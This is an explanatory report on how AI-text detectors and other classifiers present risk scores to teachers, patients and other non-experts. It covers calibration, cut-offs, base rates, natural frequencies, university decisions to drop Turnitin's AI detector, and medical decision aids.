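# Communicating AI risk scores to non-expert decision makers

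## What a classifier reports and what the person must decide

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into groups, such as spam or ordinary mail, harmless mole or cancer, and human or machine prose. Its output was long read mostly by specialists, but software companies now show it to the public as a percentage or a short verdict such as "high risk" or "possible scam", and the reader has to decide what to do. Presenting this output so that people act sensibly on it is a problem in risk communication, a field that doctors and weather forecasters developed well before AI products needed it.

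A teacher pastes a student's essay into an AI-text detector, a classifier trained to tell machine-written prose from human prose, and the screen shows "98% AI-generated". *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) begins with this scene and asks what the 98% measures. The same "98%" could be the probability that an AI system wrote the essay, the share of sentences that look machine-made, a percentile within some reference collection, or a model's raw output rescaled to resemble a probability.

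The teacher is a non-expert decision maker, someone who must act on a classifier's output without training in statistics or in how the classifier works. Other examples are a patient whose watch warns of high blood pressure, a parent reading a child's screening result, and a phone user whose screen marks an incoming call as a likely scam. A householder under a storm warning has much the same problem, though human forecasters helped produce the warning, and so does someone who sees a caution beside an AI assistant's advice. People the teacher will never meet take most of the steps between the essay and the teacher's decision.

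### From the essay to a score

The detector receives only the finished text, without drafts, notes or a record of the order in which the sentences were written. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to schools and universities, then removes headings, lists, tables, references and code, and does not score English documents with fewer than 300 words of prose. Its percentage therefore describes only the remaining prose, which may be much less than the student handed in.

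Developers also decide what "AI-written" means when they label the examples used to train the model. Schnell lists some awkward cases, such as a student who asks an AI system only to correct the grammar, one who accepts an AI outline but writes every sentence, and one who takes an AI draft and rebuilds each paragraph. Developers either label each of these cases as AI-written or not, or leave it out of the training data. If the school's rule draws the line somewhere else, the classifier's result can be accurate by the developers' definition without telling the teacher whether the student broke the rule.

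A risk score is the number a classifier gives a case. Turnitin's model, whose English version the company rebuilt in October 2026, scores each sentence of a text from 0 to 1, taking the surrounding sentences into account. A score in this range looks like a probability but need not be one. To be useful, it only has to put cases in roughly the right order, with machine-written sentences mostly above human ones. In *Forks Over Knives*, a review of the tools courts use to predict reoffending, Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020) point out that a popular measure of such models rewards only correct ordering. A model that gave every machine-written sentence 0.52 and every human one 0.51 would get full marks on that measure.

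### When a score is also a probability

A classifier's scores are calibrated when they match outcomes, so that about 70% of the cases scored 70% turn out positive. Developers can check this by grouping past cases by score and counting the positives in each group. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the neural networks of that time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, and that a simple fix called temperature scaling often worked. It divides the network's raw outputs by a single number before converting them into probabilities. Developers choose that number using cases kept out of training. The method changes the percentages but not the order of the cases. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), some later families of network are both accurate and well calibrated, so poor calibration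 is not inherent to neural networks.

Calibration is reliable only for the kinds of cases on which the developers checked it. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) studied detectors of deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images of people. A correction fitted to familiar forgeries failed on forgeries from generators the detector had not met, and it failed worst where the detector was worst at telling real from fake. Ordinary corrections worked again when he had labelled examples from the new generator. People facing a new kind of fake have the greatest need for these corrections but lack the examples required to make them.

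The person reading the score cannot see how carefully the developer did this step, so a careful developer's 98% looks the same as a careless one's. Turnitin acknowledged in 2023 that educators struggle with the numbers even when the developer explains them.

### Cut-offs and labels

A threshold, or cut-off, is the score above which a system raises a flag or changes its label. Turnitin applies one to every sentence, labelling those above it "AI" and the rest "Human". The document's percentage is the share of evaluated sentences labelled "AI". So if this is the teacher's detector, 98% means that something like 49 out of 50 sentences got that label. Suppose the cut-off were 0.5 (the company's guide gives no figure). An essay with 49 of its 50 sentences scoring 0.51 and another with 49 of 50 scoring 0.99 would both show 98%, although the evidence in the two essays is very different.

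Turnitin has also set a cut-off at 20%. Documents that score below it get an asterisk instead of a number, because the company wants to avoid false alarms in that range. Round figures like this are common. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* describes the same habit in medicine, where guideline writers favour values that staff can remember over those that would do patients least harm.

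The cut-off determines which mistakes a classifier makes, and two rates describe them. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* cites the company's 2023 figure that the detector would flag 842 of 1,000 AI-written documents. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier flags. Turnitin puts its own rate below 1% for documents that score above 20%, and it checks each new model on more than 700,000 papers written before ChatGPT. A higher cut-off lowers both rates, so it produces fewer false accusations but more misses. Turnitin chose this trade-off deliberately, and accepts that a document it marks as 50% AI may contain 65%.

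The person who bears the consequences of a classifier's cut-off rarely sees the trade-off it makes between false alarms and missed cases. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) note that the companies behind the commercial detectors they tested each choose a cut-off by a private method and do not disclose it. The scores also follow no common scale, so an 80 from one company is not comparable to an 80 from another.

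Researchers often start from the false positive rate they want and set the cut-off to match. *IdeaLens* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-supplied ideas in long texts, uses the score that only 1% of 80,000 human-written documents exceeded. That 1% rate applies only to documents like those 80,000, and a difference in length alone can change it. In *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), with cut-offs set to flag 5% of human passages of 200 tokens (word pieces), one detector flagged 29% of human passages of 10 tokens and another flagged 1%.

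The last output is the verdict label, a word or colour shown in place of the score or beside it. GPTZero, a commercial detector, labels a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and adds low, medium or high confidence. Someone checking a student's work then has to decide whether "Mixed" counts against the student, which in effect sets a new cut-off. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), counting "Mixed" as AI use and accepting lower confidence raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold.

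Labels also hide differences between the cases they cover. Greene and colleagues give the example of a developer who calls everything from 0.50 to 0.99 "high risk", and add that agencies often adjust a tool's output until each risk level holds about as many people as they expected. "High risk" therefore has no fixed probability. With one hospital model, described in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, nearly 70% of the neurological patients in the group at "high risk" of dying in hospital went home alive. Labels are still useful in settings such as an emergency ward, where there is no time to discuss percentages and a category that comes with an instruction prompts people to act. But besides dropping detail, a label changes how people judge the case.

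### How far to trust a flag

Sensitivity is the share of machine-written essays that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written essays that it flags. A teacher with a flagged essay does not know whether a machine wrote it, so the useful number is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that really are positive. This depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that really are positive, which a detector cannot find in the essay.

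$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

The share of flags that are correct is the number of correct flags divided by the total number of flags. This is easier to follow with counts of essays. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% checks 10,000 essays from a group where AI use is fairly common, and another 10,000 from a group where it is rare.

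| Of 10,000 essays | 10% are AI-written | 1% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI-written and flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Human-written | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Human-written and flagged | 90 | 99 |
| All flags | 990 | 189 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 91% | 48% |

The detector is the same in both columns and wrongly flags about the same number of honest students, 90 or 99. It correctly flags fewer essays where AI use is rare, so a flagged essay there is slightly more likely to be the student's own work than not.

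These error rates are realistic for 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran three commercial detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words. Two detectors flagged none and the third flagged 4%. The detectors missed 1% or less of the text that an AI system wrote from a plain request, but between 10% and 18% when the system imitated a particular author's style. A sensitivity of 90% is therefore realistic for students who make some effort to hide their use of AI. The two detectors that flagged no human passages may still have a false positive rate above zero, because a detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human texts would flag none of 495 about one time in twenty. If the false positive rate is 0.6% instead of 1%, the share of correct flags in the right-hand column rises from 48% to 60%. If it is 4%, the share falls to 19%.

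The Apple Watch's hypertension alert catches 41.2% of people with high blood pressure and wrongly alerts 7.7% of those without it, according to figures in the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*. The meaning of an alert depends on the wearer's age, because high blood pressure is much more common in older people. According to ConsultantLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*, an alert raises the probability of high blood pressure from 14% to 47% for a wearer under 30, and from 45% to 81% for one aged 60 or over. If the older wearer gets no alert, the probability only falls to 34%, so they may still have high blood pressure.

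Even a calibrated percentage depends on a base rate, that of the cases on which the developers calibrated it. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, provided that the AI-written and the human-written texts are each still of the same kind as before. The conversion is simplest in odds, where a probability of 98% is 49 to 1. If the developers calibrated on a collection that was half AI-written, the odds before seeing any essay were 1 to 1. In a school where 1% of essays are AI-written, they are 1 to 99, so the teacher must divide 49 by 99, which gives odds of about 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. Where 10% are AI-written, the same 98% becomes 84%. Few teachers know either base rate, and hardly any product prompts them for one.

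### When to act

Turnitin, which makes an AI-writing detector, leaves any finding of misconduct to the instructor. The University of Wisconsin-Superior's guide, *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, tells staff that the score is inconclusive and that they must use their own judgement and knowledge of the student. Schnell separates the claim that a text resembles machine prose from the claim that a machine produced it, and both of those from claims about what the student did and whether it broke a rule. A detector can help with the first claim and perhaps the second, but the others need other evidence.

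Even a trustworthy probability does not settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes may differ greatly in cost. Write $p$ for the probability that the case is positive, $C_{\text{false}}$ for the cost of acting on a negative case, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ for the cost of ignoring a positive one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting goes wrong with probability $1 - p$, so its expected cost is $(1 - p) \times C_{\text{false}}$. Doing nothing goes wrong with probability $p$ and has an expected cost of $p \times C_{\text{miss}}$. Acting is the cheaper choice when

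$$(1 - p) \times C_{\text{false}} < p \times C_{\text{miss}}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The rule depends only on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other, so the harms don't need to be measured in money. If the teacher thinks that reporting an honest student for misconduct is 19 times as bad as letting a machine-written essay through, the rule gives 19 / (19 + 1), and the teacher should report only above 95%. The phone user can hang up and ring the bank back on its published number. If falling for a scam is 19 times as bad as hanging up on a genuine caller, the rule gives 1 / (1 + 19), and the phone user should hang up at anything over 5%. A company that set one warning at 50% for both would leave the phone user talking to callers with a 40% chance of being criminals, and would encourage the teacher to report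 students with a 40% chance of being innocent.

It can therefore make sense to act on something that is probably not true. Elkan's example is a bank that declines a large card payment although the payment is most likely legitimate. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) take a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the harm of an unnecessary operation at 5 and the harm of a missed cancer at 95. Patients whose cancer is caught still suffer harm, which they put at 15, so missing a cancer adds 80. The threshold is then 5 / (5 + 80), about 6%. The threshold that made the fewest mistakes in their data was 31%, because counting mistakes treats a needless operation and a missed cancer as equally bad. At a 6% threshold, the model finds 98% of the cancers and wrongly flags 39% of the benign tumours,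 compared with 76% and 10% at a 50% threshold.

Nobody can put precise numbers on the harm from each kind of error. Wynants and colleagues accept this, and suggest asking how many false alarms a person would tolerate to find one true case. Someone who would tolerate 16 has a threshold of 1 / (1 + 16), or about 6% again. A rough answer is enough to tell whether the threshold should be near 5% or near 95%.

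A missing $p$ is harder to work around, because a teacher with an uncalibrated score and an unknown base rate has nothing to compare with the threshold. Jabarian and Imas offer institutions a method that doesn't need $p$. The institution chooses a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, and adjusts the detector's cut-off to meet it. This protects honest students as a group, and the false positive rate is probably the best single number for a school to control. The cap helps less with a particular essay, because the detector in the table meets a 1% cap in both columns, but its flags are right 91% of the time in one and 48% in the other.

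Instead of filing a misconduct report, the teacher can ask the student to explain the argument or extend it to a new example. This does far less harm than a report if the student is honest, and it produces evidence not found in the finished essay. If a needless conversation is a quarter as bad as a missed case, the threshold for having one is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Both 48% and 91% are above that threshold but below the 95% this teacher would want before making a report.

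## What people take the percentage to mean

To compare a detector's percentage with a threshold, a teacher has to know what it is a percentage of and what the developer assumed when calculating it. Few detectors show this on screen, so people fill in their own answers, usually without noticing that anything was missing.

### A percentage of what

Weather forecasters faced this problem decades before software companies did. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens whether that forecast means one of three things: it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Forecasters mean the third, that when conditions are like today's, at least a little rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten. Tomorrow may well stay dry on that reading, while the other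 two treat rain as certain and leave only its place or duration in doubt.

About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the forecasters' meaning, the one about days. In the European cities only a fifth to a third did, and the most common choice was "30% of the time". People there also tended to pick the forecasters' meaning as the worst of the three, and one Milanese called it "most absurd". When the researchers asked people to explain the forecast in their own words, several thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

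Seeing rain percentages often did little to teach people what they meant. American media had carried them since 1965 and Dutch media since 1975, but in a comparison of European cities, people with longer exposure did not understand them better. Fifteen years after that comparison, only a fifth of the people in a German survey knew what a 30% chance of rain was, according to Research in Germany's *How well do Germans understand weather risks* (2020). Official explanations sometimes made things worse. The Dutch weather institute's website told readers that a higher percentage meant the forecaster was more certain, and then matched the percentages to phrases such as "in some places".

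Gigerenzer and colleagues trace the confusion about what a percentage means to a missing reference class, the group of events that a probability refers to. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have a problem, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. He discovered the misunderstanding only after he began stating the risk as a number of patients out of ten.

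Misreading a rain forecast made little difference to when people would take an umbrella. Those who understood the forecast would take one at a 56% chance of rain on average, those who thought the percentage referred to time at 54%, and those who thought it referred to the region at 51%. But an umbrella is a sensible response to all three readings, whereas different readings of an AI-text detector's number should lead to different actions.

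### Thirty per cent of an essay, or a thirty per cent chance

Detector makers use percentages for different quantities. Turnitin's score is a share of the essay's prose. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) defines the score similarly and gives the example of a ten-page paper scored at 30%, which probably contains about three pages of machine-like text. Copyleaks also reports a share, and Sheridan College's *Copyleaks* warns staff that a score of 100% does not mean the system is certain. The detector judges text in large chunks, so it can mark a human-written phrase as AI because of the surrounding sentences.

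On a support page updated in October 2026, GPTZero defines its percentage as the model's confidence in its classification of the entire text, so "100% AI" does not mean that a machine wrote every sentence. Users evidently read it as the share of the text that AI wrote, because GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* addresses writers who did all the work themselves and were puzzled by a "6% AI" result. GPTZero has also acknowledged that, without a separate label, a 50% score could mean either that there is an even chance AI wrote the text or that AI wrote half of it.

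Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector to writers and marketers, defines its score in two ways. On its help page *Human-Written Content Flagged as AI*, the company calls the score a confidence signal and tells readers not to take it for the percentage of words that AI wrote. But in the blog post *Is That Text AI or Not*, the company's founder, Gillham, tells readers that the score shows the percentage of their text that is likely AI. A comparison chart later in the same post describes the score as confidence again.

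The difference matters most in the middle of the scale. If 30% is the share of the text flagged as AI-written, the student may have pasted in three pages of a ten-page essay. If it is the detector's confidence that the essay contains AI writing, the student more likely than not wrote the whole essay. A teacher who changes detectors, or whose student brings a result from a different one, cannot tell from the number alone which meaning applies.

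Detectors also differ in how they handle low scores. False positives were educators' main worry in the first weeks of Turnitin's detector, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023), and the company found that results in real use differed from those in its laboratory tests. Turnitin now shows an asterisk instead of scores from 1% to 19%, though reports from before July 2024 may still show the numbers. Pangram treats a score below 20% as a sign of ordinary writing software, but suggests that a school that bans AI entirely should investigate even a 15% score, which Turnitin would hide. GPTZero uses verbal labels, with "highly confident" for an error rate below 2%, "moderately confident" for about 10%, and "uncertain" for 14% or more. When unsure, it leans towards "human".

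None of these companies defines its percentage as the chance that the student cheated, and whether a student cheated also depends on the school's rules. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took 306 abstracts that scholars had published between 2013 and 2015, before ChatGPT existed, and had an AI model rewrite the prose to sound more human. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts and GPTZero 38%, though neither had flagged any of the originals. The detectors correctly identified AI editing, but the scholars had supplied the ideas and written the first drafts. The results do not show how often the detectors would flag work by a student who used AI only to correct grammar.

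Teachers who are used to plagiarism software may expect to be able to check an AI detector's result. A plagiarism report links to the matching source, so a teacher who has misunderstood the percentage can still compare the passages. An AI detector has no source to link to, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, and Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* lists this among the university's reasons for not adopting the detector at launch. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) similarly complains that a bare score gives users no idea why a detector got a text wrong. Highlighting shows a teacher which sentences the detector flagged, but not whether it was right to flag them.

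### Scores out of a hundred

People have the same trouble with scores that have no percent sign. In *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026) showed 30 residents of Los Angeles County the screens of a planned phone app that would estimate a home's wildfire risk from photographs. The result screen read 72/100, high risk, give or take 10 points. Participants rated the layout 4.1 out of 5 on average, but when they were asked what was unclear or missing, the most common theme was how to interpret the score, including what "72/100 High Risk" really meant.

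The 72 had no set meaning, because it was only an illustration and the team had not yet built a model. It could have become the probability of a house burning within some number of years, its rank among nearby houses, or a count of hazards such as shrubs and slope. Of the 30 participants, 16 preferred a colour band, 8 a number and 6 a descriptive label, but a red band would not explain what the score measured either. The study did not test whether any format led to better understanding.

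In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, Krsek, Ye and colleagues (2026) showed 44 Reddit users comic strips about someone drafting an anonymous post with a tool that estimated *k*, the number of people who fit the personal details in the post. If *k* is 100, a hundred people fit the description, so a higher *k* is safer. Two participants read the scale backwards. One thought *k* = 100 meant that the details would tie the writer to her workplace with 100% certainty, and the other thought 100 was the highest possible score and so meant extreme danger.

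Others read *k* = 20 as a one-in-twenty chance that someone would identify the writer. This mistake is more understandable, since a stranger guessing at random among the 20 would succeed that often, but an employer who knows the staff is not guessing at random. Seven of the 44 participants misread the risk in some way. A sample this small can show which misreadings occur but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. The participants were also writing stories about a character, with nothing of their own at stake. Krsek and colleagues suggest replacing "k=20" with a sentence saying that the details in your post could narrow your identity down to 20 people, which names the reference class, as the psychiatrist learned to do.

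### Given what

A reader who knows exactly what a percentage counts can still reverse its meaning. *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* gives the example of a breathalyser, with invented figures. One driver in ten is drunk, and the device gives a positive result for 90% of drunk drivers and half of sober ones. Of 1,000 drivers, 90 of the 100 drunk ones and 450 of the 900 sober ones test positive, so only 90 of the 540 drivers who test positive, or 17%, are drunk. A reader could easily take the 90% to mean that a driver who tests positive is 90% likely to be drunk.

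The 90% is the chance that a drunk driver tests positive. The 17%, the positive predictive value, is the chance that a driver who tests positive is drunk. Manufacturers usually advertise the first number, but a decision at a hearing depends on the second. Everyday phrases such as "90% accurate" could describe either. Similarly, GPTZero's "error rate" of less than 2% could mean that the detector misjudges fewer than 2% of human-written texts, or that fewer than 2% of its highly confident results are wrong. The previous section's table shows how much those two rates can differ.

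Mistaking a detector's accuracy for the chance that a flag is correct is hard to notice because it sometimes gives the right answer. Schnell imagines a detector that correctly classifies 95% of machine-written essays and 95% of human ones. If half of all essays are machine-written, 95% of flags are correct, so a teacher who confuses the two probabilities still gets the right number. If only 1% are machine-written, the same confusion is a serious error because only 16% of flags are correct.

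Most people cannot work out the second number even when they have all the figures. *Measuring people's covariational reasoning* cites a meta-analysis in which 4% of participants solved problems of this kind.

### Counting people instead

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) made these problems easier by restating the percentages as natural frequencies, which are counts from one imagined group. Their best-known problem is to work out how many women with a positive screening mammogram have breast cancer. In percentages, 1% of the women screened have cancer, 80% of those with cancer test positive, and so do about 9.6% of those without it. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* gives the problem in counts. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 test positive. The answer is 80 out of 1,030, or 7.8%.

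The calculation is shorter with counts because they already include the base rate. In the percentage version, 9.6% looks small beside 80%, and the reader has to remember that it applies to 99 times as many women. Counts only help in this way if they come from the same group. A leaflet that gives "80 out of 100" for women with cancer and "10 out of 100" for women without it leaves out the base rate, just as the percentages do.

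Researchers have repeated the comparison with people who might be expected to do well, including medical students (*Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*) and managers (*Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*). The 4% figure comes from McDowell and Jacobs's (2017) meta-analysis of about two decades of experiments.

| Study | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
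|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, university students | 16% | 46% |
| *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students | 7% | 45% |
| *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, managers | 20% | 39% |
| McDowell and Jacobs, meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |

Counts raised the share of correct answers in every row, often by a lot. On one of the medical students' four problems, it rose from 1% to 59%. But in every row most people still got the answer wrong, even though the experiments gave them every figure they needed and asked them to calculate. A teacher at the end of a day's marking is unlikely to do better. Natural frequencies are a good way to present the numbers, but a company that wants teachers to know what share of flags are correct should do the division and print the result. Because no format can supply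 the base rate, the company would also have to assume one, or show the counts for a school where AI use is common beside those for one where it is rare.

Results from two tests in a row are even harder to interpret. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, suspected that natural frequencies may be less suitable for this and compared them with odds in a trial of 329 medical and psychology students. Among the medical students, natural frequencies still raised the share of correct answers by about 30 percentage points on problems with two or three pieces of evidence. A teacher who runs a flagged essay through a second detector faces this kind of problem, but the two results may also be related. In Karr and colleagues' data, the scores of Pangram and GPTZero rose and fell together (a rank correlation of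 about 0.7), so a second flag is weaker evidence than it would be from an independent detector.

### What universities did with the numbers

On 11 February 2026 Bill Davis, a vice provost at Washington State University, told instructors that the university had cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector but kept the plagiarism checker. The first reason Davis (2026) gives in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* is an estimate of how much work the detector wrongly flagged. Turnitin analysed 148,547 pieces of work at the university in the autumn of 2024, so at a false positive rate of 1%, he estimates, it probably flagged about 1,485 of them wrongly.

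A false positive rate applies only to human-written work, but Davis multiplied it by everything that students handed in. If a fifth of the work was AI-written, his figure falls to about 1,190. He also attributes a rate of 1–2% to Turnitin, which is higher than the company's own figure. According to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), Vanderbilt University made the same calculation in 2023 and estimated 750 wrong labels among 75,000 papers. The calculation was nearly right in that case, because students had submitted those papers in 2022 and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November.

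Even when the arithmetic is right, people can reasonably disagree about whether a detector is good enough. Suppose a tenth of Washington State's 148,547 pieces were AI-written and the detector caught 90% of those. It would have flagged about 13,400 pieces correctly and 1,340 wrongly. A hearing board could reasonably call a flag strong evidence, since 91% of flags are right, while a vice provost who has to answer to the students behind 1,340 wrong flags in a single term could reasonably call the detector unacceptable.

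Davis also reports that between 2023 and 2025, a third of the hearing-board cases about inappropriate AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted a detector result with nothing to support it. The boards decided only that the evidence was not enough, so this doesn't show that a third of the accused students were innocent. But Washington State did not allow a detector result as the only evidence, and Turnitin tells instructors to treat the score as a single data point, so these cases are good evidence that many instructors took the percentage as proof anyway.

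Davis names six other universities that have banned the detector's use in misconduct cases, including Berkeley, Michigan State and the University of Washington. Error rates were not the only reason for these decisions. When the detector came out, Colorado State objected that it could not turn the score off. Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) attributes the end of its whole Turnitin licence to budget cuts, privacy, equity and doubts about how well the software works. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 for its claim that detectors are unreliable.

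### The case for keeping a detector

Detectors have improved a good deal since those studies. One of the most alarming results dates from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, all of them human-written. On average, as Schnell recounts, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays. The recent figures look very different. Two of the three detectors that Epoch AI tested in 2026 flagged none of its human passages, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports very low false positive rates for the plain "AI" label of both GPTZero and Pangram. Karr and colleagues found no false flags among their 306 older abstracts. (As with Epoch AI's passages, a clean result on so few texts does not prove a rate of zero.)

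Their newer abstracts are harder to interpret because nobody knows which of those scholars had used AI. Pangram flagged 15% of the 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 9%. Neither detector flagged any of the older ones, so AI help is probably the main reason. But the rates differ sharply by subject, with Pangram flagging 2% of the chemistry abstracts and 27% of those in theology. Karr and colleagues found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to get higher scores. Either theologians use AI far more than chemists do, or some of those flags are errors, and the difference matters to a university that sets one rule for every department.

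Missed cases are now the bigger weakness. When Karr and colleagues ran AI rewrites through a "humanizer", a program that disguises machine prose, Pangram and GPTZero flagged about 4% or fewer. A student who uses a humanizer is therefore less likely to be flagged than one who openly polishes a draft with AI. This is a serious objection to using scores to punish students, and it means that a low score does not rule out AI use. It matters less to an instructor who only wants a hint about which essays to read more closely.

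Some of Washington State's instructors had used it this way. In *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the Faculty Senate's forum, they describe a flag as a checkpoint that prompted them to compare an essay with the student's earlier writing. They also point out that the memo's case rests largely on a use the university had already prohibited. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) likewise favours training and shared guidelines over bans, and recommends some supervised writing so that instructors can check whether a student's work is consistent. Other universities have kept the detector on these terms. The University of Melbourne still offers it with guidance for staff, and UW-Superior switched it on as recently as 2025.

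Without a detector, instructors may still suspect students of using AI, but Davis writes in his memo that even experts at spotting AI prose can wrongly accuse human writers 4% of the time or more, which is worse than the rate he gives for Turnitin. He argues that suspicion is not enough for a finding either, and that instructors should redesign their assessments to include secure elements. The instructors on the forum reply that some courses, especially online and writing-heavy ones, cannot easily move to in-person assessment.

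## Numbers, words and pictures in medical decision aids

Patients cannot consent to an operation or a drug without hearing what might go wrong, so doctors can rarely withhold risks from them the way a university can withhold a detector's percentage from its teachers. Medical researchers have therefore spent decades comparing ways to explain probabilities.

Many findings from research on risk communication went into patient decision aids. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website about one medical choice, such as whether a man with early prostate cancer should have surgery now or regular check-ups. It describes the options, gives the chances of benefit and harm for each, and helps patients work out which outcomes matter most to them.

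Stacey and colleagues review the trials of these aids for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. Their 2024 update, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, covers 209 trials with more than 107,000 participants. In the 107 trials that tested knowledge, patients who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point scale than patients who received usual care. In the 25 trials that asked patients to estimate their chances, those with an aid were 1.94 times as likely to be accurate as those with usual care. The number of patients this helps depends on how many are accurate without an aid. If 25 of every 100 patients with usual care were accurate, about 49 with an aid would be, but if only 10 were, about 19 would be.

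Each aid combined text, numbers, pictures and questions about the patient's values. The trials show that the combination helps, but not whether a percentage alone would have helped patients as much. Anyone who has to fit a risk score onto a phone screen needs evidence about each part separately.

### How the reviewers graded the evidence

Making Numbers Meaningful, an American project, is the largest attempt to gather evidence on how to present health numbers to patients or the public. The team searched for every experiment up to 2020 that compared ways of doing this, and found 316 articles about probabilities. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) reports 1,119 separate findings from those articles.

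In the Making Numbers Meaningful systematic review, a finding is the result of comparing two formats for one kind of task and one outcome. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical study that compares percentages, icon arrays and bar charts, and measures what people remember, whether they can identify the best treatment and which treatment they choose. The study would produce nine findings, one for each pair of formats on each outcome. The team kept these findings separate because a format that helps people remember a number may have no effect on which treatment they choose.

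Two reviewers scored each finding from 1 to 10 for credibility. They considered the sample size, the statistics, the risk of bias and whether the formats were truly comparable, and they set aside anything that scored 4 or lower. They then graded each group of similar findings:

- **Strong:** at least two findings, some or all of them highly credible, largely agree.
- **Moderate:** findings of middling credibility largely agree, or more credible ones agree only in part.
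- **Weak:** findings of middling credibility agree only in part, or there is a single highly credible finding.
- **Insufficient:** there are too few findings, or they contradict each other.

The grade describes how sure the reviewers are, and there can be strong evidence for a tiny effect or for no effect.

### Percentages, "1 in X" and decimals

A 5% chance, a 5 in 100 chance and a 1 in 20 chance are equal, but people don't react to all three in the same way. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, report strong evidence that a chance feels larger as "1 in X" than as a percentage or a rate per 100 or 1,000. Sixteen of the 22 findings showed this effect and the other six showed no difference. Percentages and rates per 100 felt alike in all five of the straightforward comparisons. A designer can therefore replace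 "5%" with "5 in 100" without changing how large the risk feels, but replacing either with "1 in 20" is likely to make it feel larger.

Proportions such as "one in ten" may be easy to grasp, and may also make a risk feel larger, because patients can imagine themselves as the one person affected. *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice* (Moriarty, Castleton and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews about prediction models with 22 English general practitioners and 23 people who had lived with depression. Both groups generally preferred proportions to percentages. One doctor said that with "one in ten", patients "can see themselves" as the one.

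"1 in X" also makes two risks harder to compare, according to Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, because the larger number stands for the smaller risk. Two of the Reddit users in Krsek and colleagues' study made a similar mistake, taking a high *k* to mean danger. Rates are easier to compare when they share a denominator, as in "4 in 1,000" and "3 in 1,000". Comparing "1 in 250" with "3 in 1,000" requires a calculation. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found that people also do sums with rates more accurately when the denominators match.

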